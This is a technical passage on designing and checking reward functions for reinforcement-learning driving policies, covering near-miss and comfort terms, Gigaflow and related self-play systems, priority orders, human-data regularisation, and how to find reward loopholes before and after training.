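A strict guarantee can slow learning. If the potential is zero at every ending and only the goal earns a reward, all failed drives from the same starting point have the same return, so stopping 10 m from the goal earns no more than stopping 400 m away. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves the final potentials at their ordinary values to speed up learning, although this may change the best policy.

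That trade-off is easier to justify if the shaping is temporary. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that reduces the shaping rewards during training so that only the original task remains at the end. Phasing out the progress reward, as in the highway self-play schedule, works similarly if vehicles reliably reach their destinations before that reward disappears.

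The guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, if each step's reward subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted new potential of the state it enters. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee fails if a program that reuses stored steps updates only one of these two values. Recomputing both with the current potential avoids the mismatch, but the learner's targets still shift each time the potential changes.

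Recent self-play systems differ in how much guidance they add. Sisask and colleagues combine waypoints with small rewards for speed and lane direction, while Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow. Their own system keeps the sparse reward and adds a penalty for departing from a model that imitates human drivers. Using 30 minutes of human driving, this penalty reduced at-fault collisions among recorded human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the share of vehicles leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The penalty deliberately changes the best policy, because many safe ways of reaching a destination would surprise other drivers.

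Adding reward terms may not make up for a lack of variety in the training traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward based on arrival, collisions and leaving the road with one that also covers comfort and lane alignment. After training for up to 100 billion steps, both produced policies that rarely caused collisions among copies of themselves, but neither policy coped as well with cars that followed a standard rule-based driving model.

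## Scoring near misses, comfort and traffic rules, and combining the terms

With only an arrival reward and a collision penalty, a car that misses a pedestrian by 10 cm earns the same return as one that leaves 2 m. It can also brake violently or drive through red lights without penalty. Designers therefore add terms for near misses, comfort and traffic rules, and must then decide how to weight them.

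### Measuring a near miss

Near-miss terms usually rely on one of three measures. For a gap of $d$ metres to the vehicle ahead, an ego speed of $v$ and a closing speed of $\Delta v$, they are:

- inverse distance, $1/d$;
- headway, $d/v$, the time the ego vehicle takes to cover the gap;
- time to collision, $d/\Delta v$, which applies only while the gap is shrinking.

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues gives the usual form for time to collision (TTC), a penalty that applies only below a threshold $t$:

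$$r = \begin{cases} -f(\text{TTC}) & \text{if TTC} < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is either a constant or 1/TTC.

The measures can disagree. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and meets one of two cars.

| | Close car, equal speed | Far car, closing fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 m | 50 m |
| Closing speed | 0 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Inverse distance | 0.10 | 0.02 |
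| Headway | 0.4 s | 2.0 s |
| Time to collision | none | 2.5 s |

The close car looks five times as dangerous as the far one when measured by either inverse distance or headway. A penalty for time to collision below 3 s applies only to the far car. To avoid hitting that car without changing lanes, the ego vehicle has to brake at 4 m/s² or more from that moment. Abouelazm and colleagues consider time to collision the better measure because a small value requires an immediate response, while a small gap may not be critical.

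The close car can still be dangerous. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the same half a second later, they collide at a relative speed of 4 m/s. When the ego vehicle starts braking, the time to collision is already down to 2.25 s, so the penalty begins too late to prevent the crash. A policy can learn from such crashes to keep its distance, but only if training includes enough sudden braking by cars ahead. A headway term penalises following too closely whether or not the car ahead brakes.

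A 3 s threshold on time to collision also penalises ordinary stops. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h and stops 2 m behind a queue is below the threshold for 4.4 of the 4.6 s it spends braking. The braking needed to avoid contact, $\Delta v^2/(2d)$, stays below 3 m/s² throughout this stop, but it is 4 m/s² for the far car in the example. A threshold on required braking therefore separates the ordinary stop from the far car better.

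An inverse-distance penalty works badly in queues. With 0.1 s steps, waiting for 30 s at 2 m from the car ahead adds up to a penalty of 150 before weighting, compared with 30 at 10 m, so the car would learn to leave long gaps at red lights.

The blind-junction experiment by Kamran and colleagues supports adding a near-miss term to the collision penalty, because the network also penalized for risky situations slowed down earlier.

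### When a comfort term opposes safety

Comfort terms penalise acceleration, jerk or steering. Abouelazm and colleagues found no standard for comfort that suits a reward function. The prevailing industry standard measures vibrations that affect the passenger's spine, and its results depend on the passenger's age and height. Many of the reward functions they reviewed had no comfort term.

Some steering terms penalise large angles, which also penalises sharp turns that the route requires. Others penalise counter-steering, which targets swerving more directly.

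A few designers penalise braking. Delavari and colleagues list a brake term in five of the CARLA studies they reviewed, and Abouelazm and colleagues warn that two papers' penalties for hard braking could conflict with safety.

The rewards in the Tartu self-play system by Sisask and colleagues can be used to calculate when this happens. The system subtracts up to 0.01 for every 0.1 s step in which acceleration along or across the road exceeds 3 m/s², and $C(1+0.1v)$ for hitting another vehicle. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 30 m from a stopped vehicle. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in time, but the comfort penalty over 35 steps is up to 0.35. If it brakes at 2.67 m/s², the next value in its control grid, it gets no comfort penalty but hits the vehicle at 21 km/h, for a penalty of $1.57C$.

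With $C = 1$, hard braking is clearly better. Below $C = 0.22$, the collision brings a smaller penalty than braking, ignoring discounting and the other terms. Such a driver wouldn't lose any later rewards by crashing either, because a collision with another vehicle ends the drive only if $C$ is at least 0.5. Sisask and colleagues include reckless drivers on purpose, but a designer could create one by accident. To prevent this, the designer can switch off the comfort penalty in emergencies or check that the penalty for a full emergency stop is much smaller than the penalty for the mildest collision.

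### Rules that are hard to score

Most of the rule terms that Abouelazm and colleagues found cover basics such as staying in the lane, obeying the speed limit and keeping a minimum headway. None of the reward functions in the papers enforced the speed limit strictly, because the penalty only grew with the excess speed. The reward functions also had no way to relax one rule in favour of another, for example by allowing the car to cross a lane marking to pass a broken-down car.

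Rules about stopping are harder to score because the car has to stop in some places and keep moving in others. The reward function in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a moderate reward for a correct stop, such as one at a red light, and subtracts the same amount for an unnecessary stop. The program should give this reward only once per light, because otherwise a car could collect it repeatedly by creeping forwards and stopping again.

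Benchmarks also score driving differently. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, whereas nuPlan's score doesn't penalise running red lights, but strongly rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

### Gigaflow's reward function

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use no near-miss term in Gigaflow. The table gives its rewards, where $v$ is speed in m/s and $\alpha$ is a coefficient that the program draws at random for each vehicle at the start of an episode. A step lasts 0.3 s in training.

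| Event or behaviour | Reward | Random range |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | radius 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | $-\alpha$ per step and limit | 0 to 0.1 |
| Following the lane direction | small reward, or a penalty for driving against it | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
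| Keeping to a preferred position in the lane | small reward, or a penalty further away | 0.00025 to 0.0075; position up to 0.5 m off centre |
| Reversing | $-\alpha$ per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Driving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 per second | fixed |
| Time, except when stationary | −0.000025 per second | fixed |

The vehicle must be moving slower than 3 m/s to collect the reward at its destination, but it can pass through waypoints at any speed. The comfort limits are 3 m/s² along the road, 3 m/s² across it, and a jerk of 5 m/s³ in either direction. Emergency braking therefore always incurs a comfort penalty. A full stop from 50 km/h takes about ten steps and incurs a total penalty of about 0.6 at $\alpha$ = 0.05. The penalty for a collision at 50 km/h is at least 1.4, even for the least careful driver, because the speed part of the penalty doesn't shrink with $\alpha$.

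Each copy of the policy receives its own vehicle's coefficients as inputs, so one network can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on their values. It doesn't receive other vehicles' coefficients, so it has to respond to its neighbours without that information. Some vehicles run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of vehicles occasionally fail to see others, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. They left these vehicles' experience out of the training data, so the policy learned to deal with such behaviour without learning to copy it.

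Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to 10 s or less because discounting lowers the value of rewards that come after a long wait. At $\gamma$ = 0.999 per 0.3 s step, a 10 s wait reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%, and a 60 s wait reduces it by about 18%. If those rewards are worth 4, the reductions are 0.13 and 0.73. A vehicle with a red-light penalty of 0.5 would then stop for the short light but run the long one. The policy observes a light's colour but not how long it will last, and they found that it waited properly at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

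### 1.6 billion kilometres and 17.5 years

Gigaflow's final training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It simulated 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 vehicles in each, on 128 distorted versions of eight CARLA maps. Most of this experience was routine driving with little left to learn, so the program more than doubled training speed by discarding about 80% of the steps. It kept those where the action turned out clearly better or worse than the critic had estimated.

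The trained policy scored 94.7 on average over three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 88.3 for the best earlier system. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 against 92.2. On Waymax, a simulator based on the Waymo scenes, it scored 99.2 against at most 94.3. It collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of them. In 56% of the collisions, the simulated traffic left the car no way to avoid contact, for example by swerving into it. In another 42%, the car already overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, when the scene began.

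The best-known result comes from a separate test in which copies of the policy drove only with each other. They averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, before colliding or leaving the road. That is more than 3.5 times the distance human drivers in the United States travel between police-reported crashes.

The test was much easier than training. All 50 vehicles in a world had the maximum penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. They responded predictably to commands, made 15 decisions per second instead of about three, and perceived vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side. They averaged only about 20 km/h. The result shows that one policy can drive very reliably among equally careful copies of itself, but human drivers face less uniform traffic.

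### The same approach in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues took most of their reward terms from Gigaflow but changed some of the amounts. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 instead of 1, and the random coefficient $C$ scales the whole collision penalty, so vehicles with $C$ near zero receive almost no penalty for crashing. They trained two networks, a Deep Sets network with memory and a Transformer without it, and the table compares both with Gigaflow. CARLA's driving score multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with every infraction.

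| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| Network weights | 6 million | 0.64 million | 0.60 million |
| Lanes in the training maps | 136 km | 436 km | 436 km |
| Driving score, CARLA test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| Driving score, LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Driving score, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 | 18 |
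| Waymax scenes with a collision or off the road | 0.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% |

The CARLA scores exaggerate the difference between the two approaches because only Gigaflow was trained on versions of CARLA's own maps. The Waymax comparison is fairer because neither system was trained on those maps, but Gigaflow still had far more training experience and a network about ten times larger. These differences make it impossible to tell how much the reward changes mattered.

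In CARLA, the Transformer lost most of its points by leaving the planned route, getting stuck, and breaking rules at red lights and stop signs. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

Of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, about 84% came from a mismatch between how training and CARLA define a violation. Training penalises a car for touching the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. Training never penalised this second case, so the policy did not learn to avoid it. In the other 16%, the policy avoided the training penalty by driving round the stop line through the oncoming lane.

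Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the loophole by adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red. That penalty should depend on the colour of the light when the car entered. Otherwise it would also apply to a car that entered on green and was still clearing the junction.

Of 56 failures examined in Waymax, about a third involved the road edge: the car either drove too close to it or swung its rear end into it during a turn. In 14%, the car hit a vehicle that braked ahead of it or came from the side, and in 13% it left too little room while passing. Another 20% began with a vehicle appearing in front of the car or inside it.

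The Transformer also covered 20% more distance than the human drivers in the same scenes, and Deep Sets covered 37% more. A near-miss term might have discouraged some of the close passes, but Sisask and colleagues didn't test one.

### Yielding without a reward for it

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common there, Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for crossing a stop or yield line. Gigaflow's reward function has no such penalty either, although the main text of its paper mentions penalties for running stop signs.

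In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Sisask and colleagues tested whether the policy had learned right of way by setting up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. The cars would have collided if neither had changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed only one encounter, so the two copies of the policy had evidently learned to avoid each other by some other cue. This behaviour could be dangerous in mixed traffic, because a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

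They also tested 64 pedestrian crossings. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian walked across without reacting, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15% and passed behind in 71%. Passing behind avoids a collision, so the reward function did not favor stopping over passing behind.

The missing terms can be hard to add. A program can check whether a car crosses a line while a light is red, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line.

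### Weighted sums and coefficients as inputs

The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, adds rewards for progress and speed, a penalty for straying from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty. Each term has its own weight.

A weighted sum is easy to compute and works with any standard learning algorithm, but it fixes how much of one term offsets another. With the coefficients from Gigaflow's long test, reaching a waypoint makes up for running one red light, and a collision at 50 km/h is as bad as running 4.4 red lights. Few designers would choose these trade-offs directly. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the right weights can change with the situation. Replacing the collision term with a limit on the collision rate removes one weight, but the remaining terms still need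 weights.

Some designers switch between reward functions. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses separate functions for fast driving, comfortable driving and an emergency stop, and the passenger's request determines which applies. Switching is manageable for three requests, but Abouelazm and colleagues doubt that it can cover realistic traffic, where the number of conditions grows quickly.

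Giving the policy randomised coefficients as inputs lets the designer adjust its driving after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested 200 random settings and measured which coefficients explained most of the variation in the vehicles' paths. The preferred lane position explained the most, followed in order by the waypoint radius, the weight on lane centring and comfort.

Sisask and colleagues found that the coefficients affected safety too. Vehicles with a collision coefficient below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. Raising the off-road coefficient above 0.25 had no further effect, so a designer can't keep making the policy safer just by raising the coefficients it takes as input.

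The designer still has to choose the coefficients for actual driving. Sisask and colleagues set them all to their maximum in the benchmarks. Training drew each coefficient independently, so fewer than one vehicle in a million had all six penalty and lane coefficients in the top tenth of their ranges. The policy therefore had little training near the combination they tested, which may have made its driving worse.

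### Priority orders

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, needs no weights. The policy compares actions by safety first and considers progress only if those actions tie on safety. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, a method by Li and Czarnecki used four levels: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. The designer had to tune a threshold for each level, and no two objectives could have equal rank.

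Without thresholds, a strict priority order can keep a car from moving. If the car is behind a stopped bus and its expected safety return is 0 for waiting and −0.001 for passing, it will wait however much progress it loses. Learned estimates of these returns also contain errors, and if the errors are around 0.05, which action looks safer is effectively random.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tolerance for each objective. Its network estimates a separate distribution of returns for every objective. If two actions differ by less than the tolerance on safety, the method compares them on the next objective. With a tolerance of 0.01, the car could pass the bus. The order can also leave two objectives unranked relative to each other. In CARLA, the method had more successful drives and fewer collisions than a standard learner that also estimated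 distributions of returns.

They describe their comparison as using the whole distribution instead of a single statistic. At each quantile, the program takes the best value that any action achieves, and it scores each action by its average distance below these values. But the best values are the same for every action, so they cancel when the program subtracts one score from another, leaving only the difference between the two average returns, in normalised units. An action with a small chance of a terrible outcome therefore gets no penalty beyond its effect on the average.

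A tolerance can also let small risks add up. If the car gives up 0.01 of its safety return at each of 100 decisions, it can lose up to 1 in total.

The designer still has to choose the order. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts from a ranking of rule groups, tries swapping every pair, and keeps the swap that most improves agreement with human judgements. It repeats this until no swap helps. The new rankings matched human judgements significantly more often than the original one. However, the search can miss a better order that would require several changes at once.

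### Adding human driving data

Human driving can supply conventions that are hard to write as rewards. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues penalise their self-play policy for departing from a small model that imitates recorded drivers. The penalty is

$$0.075\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities $\pi$ differ from the model's probabilities $\tau$ in the same situation. The table shows how the amount of human data affected driving among recorded traffic.

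| Human driving | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Beyond 30 minutes of data, the differences are within the margin of error. On its own, the imitation model trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of scenes without an accident, so self-play must have corrected many of its mistakes.

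Human data also made the remaining crashes milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 24 km/h fell from 23% to 2%. The risk of serious injury rises substantially at that level. The policy also took longer to complete an episode, averaging 64 steps instead of 38.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which observes the whole scene, and penalises the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

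The direction of the divergence affects which differences it penalises most. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues' version mainly penalises a policy for leaving out things that people do, while the SPACeR version mainly penalises it for doing things that people rarely do. Suppose human drivers brake half the time and continue half the time, while the policy brakes 99% of the time. The first version gives a divergence of 1.61, and the second gives 0.64. If the human drivers brake 99% of the time and the policy only half the time, the two values swap.

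SPACeR scored 0.741 on Waymo's test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding each action by its probability under the reference model. This reward did not improve realism without the divergence penalty, but with the penalty they could remove the arrival reward without making the driving less realistic.

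Good driving can score poorly on realism. In one recorded scene, the human driver turned into a car park, while the SPACeR vehicle continued safely along the road. Waymo's test gave the SPACeR vehicle a low score for road use because it had not followed the recorded path.

A policy can't learn a traffic rule from human driving data if it doesn't observe the cues for that rule. The policy that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained doesn't observe traffic lights, so it can't learn from recorded drivers to stop when a light turns red. In the 200 hardest scenes, it still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases.

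In TerraZero, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues train driving policies without human demonstrations. They randomise the reward weights as in Gigaflow, penalise rule violations directly, and add rule-based road users such as jaywalking pedestrians and parked cars. One of their policies scored highest among fully learned policies on both nuPlan's standard test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes. They also report realism close to that of the best self-play method that uses a human reference model.

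## Checking a specification before and after training

A designer can find many faults with a calculator and a scripted driver before spending any computing time on training. Other faults only appear in what the trained policy does. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down every element of the task.
2. Score hand-made drives, including a parked car, a crash, a quick success, a slow success and a car going in circles.
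3. Look for situations that produce the same observation but need different actions.
4. Confirm that a planner or scripted driver can succeed with the allowed actions.
5. Train, then watch recordings for loopholes.
6. Report collisions and arrivals separately from the return.

In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, Xie and Liu (2026) trained four learning algorithms on the same junction without traffic lights. Their description is complete enough to try the procedure on it.

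### Writing the task down

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Observation | position and velocity of five vehicles, 20 numbers |
| Actions | nine accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s² |
| Decision interval | 0.25 s |
| Discount factor | 0.99, an effective horizon of 25 s |
| Terminations | passing a line 30 m beyond the junction's centre, or a collision |
| Cut-off | 80 steps, or 20 s |
| Collision | two vehicles less than 0.5 m apart |
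| Other traffic | four vehicles driving straight at constant speed |

The ego vehicle drives along a straight line. If its speed after a step is $v$ and its distance to vehicle $i$ is $d_i$, the reward is

$$r = -6\left(\frac{v-5}{5}\right)^2 - 100\sum_{i}\frac{1}{d_i^2+0.01}.$$

The first term penalises any speed other than 5 m/s, and the second penalises being close to other vehicles. There is no reward for arriving and no separate penalty for a collision.

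Two weaknesses in how the simulator detects collisions are already visible in the list. The vehicles are points, so the 0.5 m is a distance between centres. Two real cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, would overlap if they crossed at right angles with their centres 2 m apart, but the simulator would record no collision.

At 5 m/s, the ego vehicle moves 1.25 m between collision checks, but the collision zone around another vehicle is only 1 m across. If the other vehicle crosses at a right angle at the same speed, the two move 1.77 m relative to each other in each step, and the simulator detects only about 57% of direct hits.

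Xie and Liu don't give the distribution of starting positions and speeds, or say whether the learners bootstrap when the 80 steps run out. Bootstrapping at that point affects whether crashing or waiting has the higher return.

Gaps like these are common. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely had a complete description. They suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also have more faults in their rewards, though nobody has tested this. They recommend writing out the full specification partly because it may help the designer notice problems.

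### Scoring drives by hand

In each drive scored below, the ego vehicle starts 30 m before the junction's centre. Its initial speed is 5 m/s, except in the parked case. The returns include the distance penalty only at the moment of contact.

| Drive | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at 5 m/s | 49 | 0 |
| Slow to 2.5 m/s and crawl | 80, cut off 9 m short | −81 |
| Brake at once, stand for 5 s, then cross | 73 | −118 |
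| Stay parked | 80 | −331 |
| Collide on step 24, vehicles 0.5 m apart | 24 | −305 |
| Collide on step 24, centres at the same point | 24 | −7,936 |

The crawling car never finishes but scores higher than the car that waits for traffic and then crosses. This is because driving at half the target speed incurs only a quarter of the penalty for standing still, and arriving earns no reward. An arrival reward of 80 would give the car that crosses the higher score.

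The mildest collision scores about the same as staying parked. If the other car crosses at right angles at 5 m/s, the distance penalty during the approach lowers the return by about 29, to −334. With no time limit, or with bootstrapping at the cut-off, the parked car's return would be −600, and the crash would score clearly better. Considering only the speed term, an extra penalty of more than 215 for any collision would make even the mildest one score worse than standing still for ever.

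The last two rows could describe the same physical crash. Two cars that drive straight through each other receive a contact penalty of 385 or 10,000 before discounting, depending on where they are when the simulator checks. If their centres pass midway between two checks, the simulator records no collision, and the distance penalty at those two checks totals only 253.

When the simulator does detect a direct hit, the contact penalty averages about 2,750, assuming the check is equally likely to fall anywhere in the collision zone. Braking and waiting for 5 s incurs a penalty of 118. By that measure, waiting is worthwhile only if it avoids a crash risk of more than about 4%, or one crash in 23 crossings.

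The car can't circle on a straight line, but it could drive back and forth. This isn't a loophole, because the speed penalty grows with the square of the error, so a car whose velocity averages zero loses at least as much reward as a parked one.

The crash scores so well because every reward in this task is negative and ending the episode stops further losses. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) found in simulations that treating the value after termination as zero can badly impair learning, depending on how the rewards are designed.

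When rewards are positive, ending the episode at a crash discourages crashes. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no collision penalty, because a crash forfeits the reward for driving fast. Copying this rule into Xie and Liu's task would encourage crashes.

The hand-made drives should include behaviour that the designer doesn't expect. *muPRL* (2024), which classifies real faults in reinforcement learning programs, lists as one fault a reward function that doesn't account for everything the agent might do. Useful additions are drives in which the car reverses, stops just short of the destination or leaves the map.

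The designer can also turn these comparisons into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward function's ranking of drives agrees with a person's:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

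In one example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds in 90% of drives and crashes in the rest averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car. These four options form six pairs. Someone who would rather leave the car parked than use the policy disagrees with the ranking of one pair and agrees with the other five, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A crash penalty of more than 90 would rank the policy below the parked car and raise the score to 1.

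Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if all the drives start from the same distribution of states, so hand-made drives should share a starting point. The coefficient doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. Ranking a crash above a parked car lowers it as much as swapping two harmless drives, so the designer still has to look at each disagreement.

### Checking the observation and the actions

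Xie and Liu's 20-number observation passes the look-alike test except that it leaves out the time remaining. The other cars hold their speed and never turn, so the positions and velocities determine what happens next. But a car standing at the junction has the same observation on step 5 as on step 75, even though waiting until the cut-off would lose it another 318 through the speed term from step 5 and only about 29 from step 75. This is harmless if the learner bootstraps at the cut-off, but if it treats the cut-off as a termination, the same observation has two different values.

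The same observation would not be enough among human drivers, whose plans do not follow from their current speed.

To test the actions, the designer needs a way to choose them that doesn't depend on learning. Xie and Liu used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the better ones. For each starting state, they searched for the sequence of accelerations with the highest return, using 8,000 candidates and 500 rounds. The search found a collision-free drive for all 4,500 states used in validation and testing.

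This result shows that the nine accelerations were sufficient and that high returns were compatible with collision-free driving from every tested start, despite the weaknesses in the reward function. The trained policies' collisions therefore came mainly from imperfect learning. However, the planner used the same simulator, so "collision-free" only means that no check found two centres within 0.5 m of each other.

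The search took about 370 s per starting state on one processor core, so all 4,500 would take about 19 days. A designer can search a smaller sample, spread the search across many cores or write a simple scripted driver instead. If the scripted driver succeeds, the actions suffice for that scene, but if it fails, a better driver might still succeed.

With recorded traffic, the designer can replay human drives through the control grid by choosing the nearest available action at each step. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) compares three versions:

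| Replayed actions | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Fine grid | 83.5% | 1.2% |
| Coarse grid | 78.0% | 3.3% |

The coarse grid tripled the collision rate before any learning. The continuous replay also missed the goal in about one drive in seven, so designers should compare a grid's success rate with that of the continuous replay, not with 100%. *Waymax* (2023) used the same test and found that human drives replayed through its discrete grid performed about as well as the other versions, so its grid was fine enough.

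### Watching for loopholes

When a trained policy does something undesirable, the designer needs to know whether the reward encourages it or the policy hasn't learned well. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded drive, changing as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the car drove round the end of a red stop line, for example, it would wait at the line in the edited drive. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole, and more training would strengthen the behaviour. If the edited drive has the higher return, the reward is sound on this point and the problem is in the learning.

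Some loopholes are in the simulator instead of the reward. The 2026 racing study found that its simulated car could switch from full left to full right steering between two steps, which no real car can do. Policies that learned to use this weaved from side to side on real hardware. The reward function therefore subtracts 2 when the product of the previous and current steering commands is −1, which happens when the steering jumps from one extreme to the other. If the penalty applies only at exactly −1, a policy could avoid it by steering slightly less than fully. Limiting how fast the simulated steering angle can change would remove the loophole.

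Designers can also use scripted policies to look for loopholes in a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts, one hopping while facing backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much. Since the scripts involved no learning, their scores showed that the reward function was at fault. The driving equivalents are short programs that make the car creep, circle, reverse or stop just before the destination.

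Videos alone may not be enough. In the same study, a robot that scratched a patient's arm scored well but once pressed with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. For driving, a recording should also show acceleration, the distance to other road users and each reward term, because a viewer can easily miss hard braking or a 10 cm gap.

Watching only the scenes that look difficult is also risky. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that searches for test scenes likely to expose faults in a reward function. One of the most useful scenes it found was a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, where the autonomous car crashed. The search worked better than choosing scenes by apparent difficulty.

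Testing should also include vehicles that the policy didn't train with. In *Human-compatible driving partners*, a PPO policy trained in self-play collided in 8.9% of drives among copies of itself in unseen scenes, but in 27.3% among replayed human drivers. Some of that increase occurs because replayed cars can't react to the car that the policy controls.

Sorting failures by cause shows which part of the specification needs work, since a larger collision penalty, for example, would not fix an unreachable destination. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* examined 200 scenes with a policy that learned from human data as well as self-play. About 35% of the failures came from unreachable destinations or errors in the recordings, another 35% from misjudging human drivers, and 25% from sharp turns or awkward destinations.

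Sisask and colleagues sorted their Transformer's 15 collisions with other vehicles in CARLA by how they happened, which a single collision count would not show. In three, the other car hit the Transformer's car from behind. In one, the other car drove into oncoming traffic, and in another, the cars already overlapped at the start. Five were side-swipes, three happened while overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two came from failing to yield at a four-way stop.

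### Return and collisions in 20,000 runs

Xie and Liu trained each of their four algorithms five times, with the same observations, actions and rewards:

- **RCPI** (rollout classification policy iteration) simulates a whole drive for each of the nine accelerations and trains the policy to pick the best one.
- **FVI** (fitted value iteration) learns the value of each state and uses the simulator to look one step ahead.
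- **DQN** is the deep Q-network.
- **D-DDPG** is a discrete version of deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains a policy to choose the actions that a critic network values most.

Each trained policy was tested on the same 4,000 starting states, for a total of 20,000 runs per algorithm. The return gap is the planner's average return minus the policy's. In the hardest layout, all four other cars crossed the ego vehicle's path. The last column counts a step each time the learner uses it to compute a training target, so for DQN and D-DDPG it includes repeated use of stored steps.

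| Algorithm | Return gap | Collisions | Collision rate, hardest layout | Steps used up to best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 0.55 | 1 | 0.02% | 36 billion |
| FVI | 20.98 | 20 | 0.38% | 446 million |
| D-DDPG | 9.92 | 26 | 0.40% | 55 million |
| DQN | 18.40 | 79 | 1.06% | 154 million |

DQN had a higher average return than FVI but crashed four times as often. Xie and Liu explain that rare collisions hardly affect an average over thousands of drives. If all 79 of DQN's collisions had been the mildest kind, they would have lowered its average return by only 1.2. Small differences in speed or distance on ordinary drives can easily outweigh that reduction.

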